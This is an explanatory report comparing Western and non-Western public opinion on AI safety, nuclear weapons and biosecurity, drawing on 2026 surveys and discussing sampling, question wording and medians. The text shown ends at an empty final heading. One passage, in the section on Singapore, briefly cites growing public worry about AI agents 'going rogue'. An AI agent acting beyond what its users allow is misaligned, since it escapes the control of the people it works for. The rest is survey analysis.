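# Do Western and non-Western publics differ on AI safety, nuclear proliferation and biosecurity?

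## What is being compared, and with what kind of evidence

Researchers who study public attitudes to catastrophic risk look at what ordinary people think about dangers that could kill millions, such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, and about the policies meant to prevent them. They have done most of this work in the United States and the United Kingdom, so it is hard to establish whether Western and non-Western publics want different policies.

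Most participants in psychology and survey experiments come from societies that psychologists call WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog (2026) polled 24 countries about nuclear weapons for *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*. They describe the literature as centred on the US, with newer studies mostly adding other democracies and US allies. There is less research on biosecurity. MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues (2020) surveyed only Australians and Americans for *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research*, which they believed was the first survey of the general public on that subject. Pollsters have asked about AI in many more countries, though YouGov, a British polling company, still presented a survey of Western societies as the most comprehensive international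 study of opinion on its topics.

The policies need much wider consent. India and China alone have more than a third of the world's people. A group of 124 states, most of them from the Global South, negotiated the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. MacIntyre and colleagues point out that an experiment on a virus in one country may harm people in another who never knew of it.

### Three policies and three kinds of question

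A policy attitude is a person's support for or opposition to something a government does or might do. AI safety policy means rules and agreements, such as regulation, pauses in development and international oversight, to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked US adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 65% said too little, 26% about right and 8% too much.

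Nuclear proliferation is the acquisition of nuclear weapons by states that lack them (horizontal) or the growth of existing arsenals (vertical). Sukin and colleagues covered both by asking whether respondents would approve if their government decided to "build nuclear weapons", or to "build more nuclear weapons" if it already had some. They also asked about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021, which bans possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Two other terms recur in nuclear polling. Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, if necessary with nuclear weapons. The nuclear taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons is always wrong.

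Biosecurity policy covers measures against pandemics and against the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous pathogens. It includes oversight of dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research done for good ends whose results or materials could cause serious harm through accident or misuse. One example is making a flu virus more transmissible to learn how pandemics start. MacIntyre and colleagues asked 552 people whether they found such research acceptable, and they could answer yes, no or unsure. These answers do not directly measure support for a policy, since a person can find an experiment unacceptable and still not want a law against it. Of those who answered, 77% had not heard of this kind of research before the survey.

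Polls on all three subjects mix questions about worry, fact and policy. A US poll that YouGov ran with *The Economist* in July 2026 included all three kinds, and its policy results could not be inferred from the other answers. On worry, 82% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about Iran possessing nuclear weapons. On fact, 77% knew that the US has nuclear weapons, but only 33% knew that France does. On policy, 31% approved of US help for a civilian nuclear energy programme in Saudi Arabia and 44% disapproved.

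South Korea is the clearest case of people expecting AI to cut jobs without being mostly worried about it. In a survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*), but only 18% were more concerned than excited about AI. Surveys by different organisations can show the same contrast. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that people in 34 of 37 countries tended to expect fewer jobs rather than more. Five days later, Diego-Rosell (2026) reported for Gallup, in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries. Both findings can be right, because a person can expect job losses and still be optimistic about AI.

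Worry and views on policy are more closely linked, but the link is still loose. Among the Americans in Annenberg's sample, 83% of those who felt very negative about AI said the government had done too little to regulate it. So did 43% of those who felt very positive, though that group had only 84 people. A country where few people worry about AI may therefore still have many who want it regulated.

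Surveys measure even worry in different ways. Pew's respondents choose between being more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Ipsos (2026), a French polling company, reports nervousness and excitement separately. On average across 32 countries, 52% of people under 35 were nervous about AI and 56% were excited. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have been both. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) adds the average answers to five questions into one score from 0 to 100. Respondents in 11 countries judged how great a risk something poses, how severe the damage would be, how soon it might come, whether the risk is growing and how prepared their country is. The index is useful because it includes AI, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and a future pandemic side by side, but it contains no policy question, and two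 countries can reach the same score for different reasons.

### Where the line between Western and non-Western runs

In this report, "Western" means Western and Central Europe, the US and Canada, Australia and New Zealand. "Non-Western" means all other countries, including rich democracies such as Japan and South Korea. Few pollsters use this division. They group countries by region, wealth or membership of a diplomatic organization, so a country may be grouped with Western countries in one survey and non-Western countries in another.

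| Country | By the definition above | Global North or South, in common usage | Income group in Pew's 2026 survey | Munich Security Index | US nuclear guarantee, as Sukin and colleagues code it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Non-Western | North | High | G7 | Yes |
| South Korea | Non-Western | North | High | Not surveyed | Yes |
| Turkey | Non-Western | South | Middle | Not surveyed | Yes |
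| Chile | Non-Western | South | High | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |
| Poland | Western | North | High | Not surveyed | Yes |

The terms "Global North" and "Global South" divide countries by wealth and political history, but there is no official list of members, and writers disagree about where to put countries such as Turkey and Chile. Income groups are more exact. For its 2026 financial year, the World Bank counted an economy as high-income if its national income per head had exceeded $13,935 in 2024. Pew Research Center used the World Bank's groups to sort 36 of the places it surveyed in 2026 into 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries. All the middle-income countries are non-Western, as are five of the high-income ones (Chile, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea). Pew's comparison is therefore close to one between Western and non-Western countries, but it includes no low-income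 countries, and the middle-income category is broad, running from $1,136 to $13,935 a head.

Countries also move between income groups, which the World Bank revises on 1 July each year. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enters high-income league for first time* reported that Turkey's vice-president said in November 2025 that his country was about to become high-income for the first time. A country near the threshold can change groups without any change in public opinion there.

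The Munich Security Conference compares the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) with what it calls the BICS (Brazil, India, China and South Africa). Japan is therefore counted with the G7, and South Korea, Turkey, Chile and Poland are in neither group. The British research firm Public First polled people in 15 countries about AI, and GZERO Media sorted the countries into "advanced" economies, including Japan, Singapore and Poland, and "emerging" ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts optimistic Southeast Asia with sceptical North America and Europe. Japan, South Korea and Chile are geographically non-Western but belong to neither of those groups.

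On nuclear questions, alliances may matter more than any of this. Sukin and colleagues group Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Poland together as countries under a US nuclear guarantee. Japanese and Polish respondents have that guarantee in common despite their other differences, while Indonesian respondents live in a country without one.

### How pollsters find people, and how people answer

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center (2026) draws its US respondents from a standing panel of randomly selected adults. In one March 2026 survey, 3,507 of the 4,046 panel members sampled responded. This response rate is high, but it counts only people who had already agreed to join the panel. Outside the US, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* used national samples surveyed by telephone, face to face and online.

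For an online quota panel, a firm selects people from a large pool of survey volunteers until the sample matches the population on a few traits. Sukin and colleagues set quotas for age and gender. They defend the method as cheaper than random sampling and about as good in published tests, and note that random telephone and internet samples tend to miss men and the elderly.

A panel can still be unrepresentative on traits that have no quota. Suppose that one in ten adults in a country has a degree, but six in ten of the panel's volunteers do. Quotas for age and gender will produce the right number of young women and old men, but most of them will be graduates. This can change a result about AI. Pew Research Center found that in many middle-income countries, people with more education and income are more likely to expect job losses, largely because fewer of them say they are unsure. An online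 panel with too many graduates would make those countries look more like rich ones than they are. The Munich Security Conference reduces the problem by adding quotas for education, income and place of residence, though no online panel can reach people without internet access. It also advises caution about its results from China, where respondents may not feel free to say what they think.

Margins of error need care for the same reason. For a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is at most 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. The Munich Security Conference gives the same figure for its quota samples of about 1,000, but the formula assumes random selection. The consultancy Narrative Strategies acknowledges in the notes to one of its own polls that such a margin does not strictly apply to a non-probability sample. The margin accounts for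 chance variation in who is selected, but not for the possibility that volunteers differ from everyone else.

Survey experiments test what changes opinion. Researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a question or scenario, so that they can trace differences in the answers to the wording. For instance, half of a sample might read that rival countries have signed a treaty limiting advanced AI, while the other half reads nothing, before both halves say whether their own country should sign. If 60% of the first half and 45% of the second say yes, the news about rivals raised support by about 15 points. MacIntyre and colleagues used a similar but weaker design, asking everyone the same questions before and after giving them all the same background information. The share who called the engineering of flu viruses unacceptable rose from 28% to 44%. The information probably caused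 much of that rise, but without a group that answered twice and read nothing, nobody can tell how much came from being asked again.

Random assignment makes the two halves of a sample comparable, but it does not make the sample representative of the country or make two countries comparable.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. If 60% of a sample agree that governments should pause AI development and 55% of the same people agree that development should go on without a pause, at least 15% have agreed with both. The tendency varies between populations, so it can make countries appear to differ when their opinions are the same. If opinion on a pause is evenly split in two countries, but 10% of people in the first and 30% in the second agree with any statement put to them, agreement with a pause will be 55% in the first and 65% in the second. Annenberg's question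 on regulation avoids this problem because respondents choose between too little, too much and about right instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

### What a median leaves out

Reports on many countries usually give a median. The analyst ranks the countries by percentage and takes the middle value or, with an even number of countries such as Pew's 18, the value halfway between the ninth and tenth. The median is useful because one extreme country has little effect on it. But each country counts equally, so Sri Lanka has as much weight as India, and the median is not the share of people across those countries who hold a view.

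Group medians also hide differences between countries. Pew Research Center reports that a median of 40% in high-income countries and 31% in middle-income countries were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of nine points. Within the high-income group, the share was 52% in the US (Pew, June 2026) and 18% in South Korea, a gap of 34 points. Judging South Koreans by their group's median would make them seem more worried than people in a typical middle-income country, when they are considerably less worried.

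## Four answers to the question

Researchers and pollsters have drawn four conclusions from surveys like these. Some see a divide between Western and non-Western publics, while others see publics that mostly agree. A third group accepts that countries differ but attributes the differences to wealth, awareness and security rather than culture. A fourth doubts that the surveys can answer the question. Most of the arguments come from work on AI or nuclear weapons, and very few come from work on biosecurity.

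### There is a divide

In February 2026, Kekst CNC, the communications consultancy that polls for the Munich Security Conference, reported an "increasingly pronounced divide" in risk perception between the G7 and the BICS. People in the G7 were most concerned about cyberattacks, financial crises and disinformation, while people in the BICS were most concerned about climate change, extreme weather and inequality. Concern about climate change and extreme weather had fallen to a new low across the G7 but remained high in the BICS.

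Kekst CNC illustrates the gap with risks other than AI, nuclear weapons and disease. It also found that both groups had become more concerned about trade wars and about the US. It was writing for companies, and its advice to test messages on local audiences promotes a service that communications consultancies sell.

Cultural psychology offers one possible explanation for the gaps that polls find, and Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) apply it to AI in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They assume that people grow up with an unspoken model of what a person is. In the independent model, which they associate with European Americans, a person is a separate individual who acts on an environment that stays in the background. In the interdependent model, which they associate with China, a person is connected to other people and to the environment, and adjusts to both. They also assume that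 people apply the same model to machines. If so, European Americans should want control over AI, and Chinese people should care more about connecting with it.

Their survey results fitted this. Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to connect with it. African Americans, whom earlier research had found to hold both models, resembled both groups. Ge and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They also asked people to imagine their ideal AI, which is a question about products rather than laws. Applying their results to AI safety policy requires assuming that people who want to control a machine themselves also want their government to control it, and some people may object to government control.

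Research on uncertainty avoidance is more relevant to policy. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede used this term for how uncomfortable people in a society are with unknown or ambiguous situations, and he scored countries on it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people in high-scoring countries such as Poland, France and Italy are more likely to demand strong regulatory oversight of AI. But all three countries are Western, and Japan's score is close to Poland's, so uncertainty avoidance could matter a great deal without making Western and non-Western publics differ. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a comparison of Germany and China, makes a more direct link to the West, suggesting that individualism and scepticism about technology may make people in countries like Germany more cautious about AI.

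If culture divides these publics, Japanese and South Korean answers should be closer to those of other Asian countries than to those of equally rich Western ones. The gap between Western and non-Western publics should also remain when researchers compare people with the same income and education. Evidence that people's values predict their opinions poorly would count against the claim. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study by Wang that used Hofstede's cultural dimensions and found that individual differences shape views of AI more than cultural context does. But *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) cites what appears to be the same study as evidence that individual and national factors both matter.

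### Publics agree more than the labels suggest

In *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog argue that Western and non-Western publics agree on nuclear weapons. They first criticize earlier scholarship for often inferring what people think from what their governments do. For example, many countries in the Global South belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones, and scholars have taken this as a sign that people there support disarmament. Scholars have therefore portrayed the Global North as thinking strategically about deterrence and the Global South as thinking morally about a ban.

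Their other premise is that people mainly want to protect themselves and their families, and that few have fixed views on a subject as remote as nuclear policy. People may therefore accept any policy that seems likely to reduce the danger, including policies that experts regard as opposites. Someone might want disarmament for other countries and deterrence for their own. Sukin and colleagues compare this with Americans who want both lower taxes and more public services, which is consistent if other people pay the taxes. Someone else might prefer disarmament but accept deterrence while disarmament looks impossible.

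None of this reasoning is specific to one region, so people everywhere should be able to support both deterrence and disarmament. In every country surveyed, a majority held such mixed views. Sukin and colleagues conclude that their results contradict "notions of a massive rift" between the Global North and the Global South.

Just before that conclusion, Sukin and colleagues compare countries by whether they have a US nuclear guarantee, not by whether they are in the North or South. Support for the treaty banning nuclear weapons was 75% in countries with a guarantee and 77% in non-nuclear countries without one. The first group includes non-Western countries such as Japan, so the figures are consistent with the conclusion but don't test it directly. Sukin and colleagues also acknowledge large differences between countries on other questions, such as whether their own government should build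 nuclear weapons. They claim that countries do not fall into two blocs, not that all publics agree.

There is similar evidence on AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved lethal force and how autonomous the machine was. In every country, support was lowest for lethal force applied by a machine without human control. Differences between countries were moderate. However, China and Taiwan were the only non-Western places in the survey, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the non-Western world.

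Flanders and Nungsari used the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, which asked people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They sorted 40,960 respondents into 11 groups by values and social position, without using their views on AI, and then checked whether the groups disagreed about it. Among people who gave an opinion, the share calling AI good ranged from 49% in the group they label religious social traditionalists to 62% in a group of secular individualists. Differences between the groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in opinion, and the rest was among people in the same group.

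In many countries, people who thought that science and technology make the world better were more likely to think AI good for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari ran a separate statistical model ten times for each of 24 countries, and in 20 of them this belief was among the ten strongest predictors in at least half of the runs. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two countries can share this pattern and still differ over AI if one has more optimists about science than the other.

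*Public Perception of AI* (2024) reports that an average of 77% of respondents across ten countries agreed that AI needs to be heavily regulated. The question asked them to agree or disagree with a statement, and people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content may have raised the figure.

If Western and non-Western publics broadly agree, majorities in most countries should be on the same side of a policy question, and countries within each group should differ from each other more than the two groups' averages differ. A policy that most Western publics support and most non-Western publics reject would be strong evidence against broad agreement, but a difference only in how worried people are would not.

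### The differences follow wealth, awareness and security

Differences between countries may reflect either culture or economic conditions. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* notes this about a survey of eight countries, including Australia, India and Nigeria.

The economic argument about AI begins with the fact that people in rich countries have heard more about it. People rarely worry about a technology they have not heard of. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of the people who have heard of AI are worried about it and nobody else is. If 90% of people have heard of it in the first country and 60% in the second, then 54% of people in the first and 36% in the second will be worried. The 18-point gap in this example comes entirely from the difference in awareness.

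Findings from the Pew Research Center fit this argument. In countries with higher national income per head, people tend to be more aware of AI and more likely to expect it to cause job losses and widen the gap between rich and poor. Pew reports these as correlations and does not claim that wealth causes the differences. It also names Singapore, which is rich, as an exception on job losses.

Many scholars of proliferation hold that governments seek nuclear weapons when they face a serious danger, and publics may support them for the same reason. Sukin and colleagues note that many of the countries where most people favour building nuclear weapons, or building more, face serious threats. They suggest that constant threats from China may have made people in Taiwan used to thinking about nuclear weapons. Jungherr and colleagues found a similar pattern among individuals in Europe, where those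 who distrusted Russia were more likely to support military uses of AI.

Threat does not explain every case, though. People in Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa are less likely than most to strongly reject nuclear use on moral grounds, yet all three countries have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Sukin and colleagues say these cases are harder to understand than Taiwan's.

If wealth and awareness explain views of AI, people in Japan, South Korea and Singapore should answer much as people in rich Western countries do. The gap between rich and poor countries should also shrink as more people hear about AI. South Koreans don't fit the first prediction well, because they are far less concerned about AI than Americans. Pew also found that concern and excitement about AI follow national income much less closely than expectations about jobs and inequality do.

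Flanders and Nungsari offer further evidence against a simple effect of wealth. They sorted their 24 countries into three groups by values and social position, again without using views on AI. The average share of people who called AI good for humanity was highest, at 66%, in the group with the fewest resources (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco). It was 61% in a more secular and better-off group that includes Canada, Sweden and the US as well as Japan, Singapore and Taiwan, and 57% in the remaining ten countries, which include Kenya, Peru and Pakistan. These figures leave out people who had not heard of AI or gave no opinion. This matters most in Indonesia and Egypt, where the people who answered were a more select part of the population.

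The explanation is also too flexible. Wealth, awareness and threat are three different causes, and anyone who chooses among them after seeing the results can explain almost any of them. A fair test would require stating in advance which cause should matter for which question.

### Present surveys cannot settle it

Survey methodologists have mostly had this argument over other subjects. Comparing two countries' averages is sound only if the samples represent their populations equally well, the questions are the same, and people with the same opinion give the same answer. Otherwise, a gap between the averages may come from the survey rather than from public opinion.

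The surveys already described do not fully meet these conditions. Online quota panels represent some populations better than others. Sukin and colleagues asked people about the US using nuclear weapons to defend an ally, but they described different wars in different countries. Most respondents in NATO countries considered a Russian attack on another member, Egyptians an Iranian attack on Saudi Arabia, and Japanese respondents an attack on Japan itself. A difference in approval might therefore reflect the war described. In the World Values Survey, 4,730 people said they had not heard of AI, but none of them were in Morocco or Singapore. Flanders and Nungsari warn that such an absence may reflect the questionnaire or its translation.

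Researchers disagree about how much these faults matter, as Yang and Ma (2026) describe in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*. Welzel and colleagues argue that critics overstate the problem and that valid comparisons are possible even when questions do not work identically everywhere. Meuleman and colleagues reply that the faults can distort averages and rankings in ways that look just like real differences between countries.

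Yang and Ma tested whether average scores could be compared between countries in a survey of trust in scientists that covered 69,534 people in 68 countries. The questions failed the test, so Yang and Ma applied a statistical correction, which worked for only two of the four aspects of trust that the survey measured. Ranking countries on the corrected scores for those two aspects changed the places of 62 countries, typically by three, mostly because the other two aspects had been dropped. The correction itself moved 36 countries, and the typical shift was one place or none. For those two aspects, then, the faults in the questions made small differences between closely ranked countries unreliable but left the broad order intact.

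If the doubts are justified, the ranking of countries should change when pollsters change the wording or the way they recruit people. If different organisations using different methods kept finding the same ranking, that would be evidence against the doubts. Repeating agree-or-disagree questions would not be enough, because acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, would affect every such poll in much the same way.

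### The points in dispute

The four answers differ on five points.

| Point in dispute | A cultural divide | Broad agreement | Wealth, awareness and security | Surveys cannot settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of worry | Western and non-Western publics differ | Countries vary, but not as two blocs | Worry about AI rises with wealth and awareness | Small gaps may come from the survey |
| Policy wanted | Publics want different rules | Most publics want similar rules | Demand follows awareness and exposure to the danger | Agreement with a statement may mean little |
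| Willingness to own or use nuclear weapons | Depends on a society's values | Exists in many countries, alongside support for a ban | Highest where people face a threat | Different scenarios produce different answers |
| Cause of the differences | Values | Mostly differences between individuals | Income, information and danger | Unknown |
| Soundness of the measurements | Good enough | Good enough | Good enough after adjusting for income and awareness | Not good enough to compare averages |

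Some of these answers can be true together. Kekst CNC reports a divide without naming its cause, so its finding would hold even if wealth explained the whole divide. Publics may also differ in how much they worry but agree on what governments should do.

Culture and wealth are rival explanations that are hard to separate. Modernisation theorists such as Ronald Inglehart argue that values change as societies grow richer. If wealth makes people more individualistic, and individualism makes them warier of AI, adjusting for income will also remove part of the effect of culture. The gap may then disappear from the results even though values helped produce it.

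Doubts about measurement affect some findings more than others. If Chinese and Italian respondents use the same scale differently, their average support for military AI is hard to compare. Each public's ranking of the six uses is more reliable, because it depends only on how people in the same country answered one question compared with another. Even if rankings of countries are rejected, it can still be true that lethal force without human control received the least support in all nine.

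## Are people outside the West less worried about AI?

On average, people outside the West are less worried about AI. Four international polls published in 2026 found more worry in Western or high-income countries than in most others. The gap is wide on questions about how AI will affect jobs and society, and smaller on questions about how people feel about AI in daily life. Pollsters have rarely compared countries on the worry that people could lose control of advanced AI, which is the one most directly relevant to AI safety policy.

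### What the 2026 polls found

Pew Research Center interviewed 41,113 adults in 35 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026, and took its US results from separate surveys in February and June. It compared high-income with middle-income countries, which is close to comparing Western with non-Western countries, and found gaps that varied widely in size.

| Median share of adults who | 18 high-income countries | 18 middle-income countries | Gap in points |
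|---|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited about AI | 40% | 31% | 9 |
| Are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% | 1 |
| Expect AI to reduce jobs over 20 years | 55% | 36% | 19 |
| Are not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% | -12 |
| Expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% | 13 |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| Have heard nothing at all about AI | 9% | 28% | -19 |

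People in middle-income countries are less concerned but no more enthusiastic. More of them are equally concerned and excited, or give no answer.

Unsure respondents account for only a little of the gap on jobs. Without them, the share expecting fewer jobs would be about 71% in high-income countries (55 ÷ 78) and 55% in middle-income ones (36 ÷ 66), which narrows the gap from 19 points to 16. The calculation is rough, because each median may come from a different country.

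Gallup, an American polling company, interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. On average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*). Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in every country except the US, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Pablo Diego-Rosell, who led the analysis for Gallup, told Gault that people who already live with a lot of stress may also feel worse about AI, though his data could not show how much this affected the results.

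Western countries rank much higher when the measure is worry alone. *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*, an article on the Italian technology news site Punto Informatico, lists Gallup's figures for people who had heard of AI. In the US, 74% of them were worried, compared with 67% in the Netherlands, 64% in Canada, 63% in the UK, 61% in New Zealand, 60% in Ireland and 57% in Malta. These were the only Western high-income countries in the survey, and they ranked first to sixth and eighth for worry.

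The Ipsos AI Monitor, which covers 32 countries, found a similar regional pattern. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (June 2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks and to be excited about products that use it. People in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Across all 32 countries, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common.

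Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media reports that the US and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion, followed by France, the UK and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive balance, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. In the US, 31% expected AI to make society better and 40% worse (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*).

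### Two ways of asking how people feel

Gallup's result appears to contradict one that Pew Research Center published in the same month. Pew also surveyed 37 countries, and Israel was the only one where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned about AI. Differences between the two surveys' questions probably explain most of the contradiction.

| | Pew | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on offer | More concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both | Yes or no to each of several feelings, including curious, happy, excited, worried, sad and angry |
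| Who answers | All adults in the sample | Only people who have heard of AI |
| Where mixed feelings count | In the middle, unless one feeling is stronger | On both sides |
| Where curiosity counts | Nowhere | As a positive feeling |
| Result across 37 countries | Median of 37% mainly concerned and 41% equally both | Average of 72% with a positive feeling and 41% with a negative one |

The same people could look pessimistic in Pew's poll and optimistic in Gallup's. Suppose that 100 people answer both. Forty are mainly concerned about AI, but 20 of those are also curious about it. Another 45 feel a little of both concern and excitement. All 45 are curious, but only ten would call themselves worried. The last 15 are mainly excited. Pew would report that 40% were mainly concerned and 15% mainly excited. Gallup would report that 80% had a positive feeling (20 + 45 + 15) and 50% a negative one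 (40 + 10).

Curiosity probably accounts for much of Gallup's positive total. Across the 37 countries, a median of 64% were curious about AI, but only 39% were happy and 34% excited, according to Punto Informatico. A person can be curious about something that frightens them, so a large positive total is weak evidence that people approve of AI.

Gallup asked about each feeling separately because many people in its tests would not choose between hope and worry. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes the tests, which took place in late 2025 with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK. One draft question asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, and an Indian woman answered that she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Separate questions record both of her feelings but not which is stronger, while Pew's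 question records only which is stronger.

The choice of question matters less in the US, where opinion is more lopsided. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys that used random samples and found more negative answers than positive ones in all five. In Pew's survey, 52% were mainly concerned, 9% were mainly excited and 37% chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

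People were still more enthusiastic in a poll for Google, for which Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025. Google, which sells AI products, reports that 69% of people in India and Mexico were excited about AI, compared with 33% in the US. In the same year, Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* found that "more excited than concerned" was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries surveyed, which included India.

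Ipsos polled people online, which may have added to the difference. Pew found that people with less education and people who use the internet less often were especially likely to be concerned about AI. An online poll misses more of these people in India than in the US, so it tends to exaggerate the gap between the two countries.

### How the countries rank

The two groups of countries overlap very little in Gallup's and Public First's results, and more in Pew's.

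| Poll and measure | Western countries, most negative first | Other countries, most negative first |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025: more concerned than excited | US and Italy (50%), Australia and Greece (about half) | Brazil (about half); at the low end, India (19%) and South Korea (16%) |
| Gallup, 2026: worried, among people who have heard of AI | US (74%), Netherlands, Canada, UK, New Zealand, Ireland, Malta (57%) | One country between Ireland and Malta, and all the rest below Malta |
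| Public First, 2026: AI will make society better or worse | US, Canada, France, UK, Germany; Poland in the middle | Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Singapore and South Africa in the middle; then Brazil, India, Vietnam and Nigeria |

The figures for the US, Italy, India and South Korea in the first row come from Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The five non-Western countries in the middle of Public First's ranking are listed alphabetically.

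Gallup's results so far probably exaggerate how distinct the West is. Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results from Germany or France when he told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". Five of Gallup's seven Western countries are mainly English-speaking, and a sixth, Malta, has English as an official language. YouGov found a divide within the West, reported in *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*. The Netherlands ranks second in Gallup's results, so worry is not confined to English-speaking countries, but Gallup has too few countries from continental Europe to show how typical the Dutch are.

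Germany's level of concern about AI may well fall within the range of non-Western countries. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 26% of Germans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard less. The overall German figure must lie between these two, so it is well below the 52% in the US and could be close to the 31% median in middle-income countries.

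Brazil shows how much a country's ranking can depend on the question asked. In 2025, about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in Australia and Greece. A year later, Public First found that Brazil was one of the four countries where people were most confident that AI would improve society. Opinion could have changed in that year, or Brazilians may dislike AI's spread through daily life but still expect the country to gain from it.

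South Korea is harder to classify. Only 18% of people there are mainly concerned about AI, although most expect it to cut jobs and many expect it to widen inequality. Another 61% are equally concerned and excited, and 21% are mainly excited. If people who are equally concerned and excited count as concerned, the share is 79% in South Korea and 89% in the United States, and the gap between the two countries shrinks from 34 points to ten. South Koreans and Americans differ mostly in whether their concern outweighs their excitement, and much less in whether they are concerned at all.

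Japan does not clearly fit either the Western or the non-Western pattern. About half of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI in 2025, as in Germany and France, according to the technology news site Futurism. But Japan was not among the countries with the most negative or the most positive views of AI in Public First's poll. The share of young adults who are mainly concerned about AI has grown since 2025 in Japan, as it has in Brazil, Poland and Australia.

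People in Singapore and Israel are much more positive about AI than Americans, even though both countries are rich and use AI heavily. Cave reports that both have a higher share of daily users than the US, and that more than two-thirds of people in each told Gallup AI would mostly make daily life better. The Vietnam director of a Singapore-based start-up accelerator told Cave that worry was growing in Singapore as people read about AI agents going rogue. Pew had finished its interviews in Singapore by mid-May, so its figures may already be out of date.

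Nigeria and India come closest to fitting the idea that people outside the West are optimistic about AI. Nigerians were the most positive about AI in Public First's poll, and Nigeria was one of only four countries where most people told Gallup they trusted AI's answers a lot or completely. Indians were among the least concerned in Pew's 2025 survey and among the most optimistic in Public First's poll. But only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI in 2025, which means many of their opinions rest on little information and could change quickly.

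People in poorer countries are not always optimistic about AI, however. In Gallup polling, the share of people who said AI would help their country was slightly lower in Egypt and Bangladesh than in the United States, where it was 36%. In China it was 93%, though that figure needs the same caution as any poll there.

Despite these exceptions, the top and bottom of the ranking are consistent across polls, though the middle is much less certain. Americans are among the most worried in all these polls, and Indians are among the most positive in the Pew, Public First and Google polls. These organisations asked different questions and recruited respondents differently, so a flaw in one survey is unlikely to explain both results.

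### Awareness and use

Lack of awareness cannot explain the whole gap in worry. Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI how they felt about it, and those in Western countries were still the most worried.

Knowing more about AI also affects different worries differently. In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to expect job losses, partly because fewer of them were unsure. In many countries, these people were also more optimistic about AI overall. A public that learns more about AI may therefore expect more job losses and still become less concerned about AI overall.

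Gallup also found that in almost every country, the people who used AI most were the least worried, although Western countries combine heavy use with high worry. In the US, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never tried AI. Even American daily users were about as worried as the Dutch public, which was the second most worried public in the survey. Gallup cannot tell whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust AI use it more.

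### A recent and growing gap

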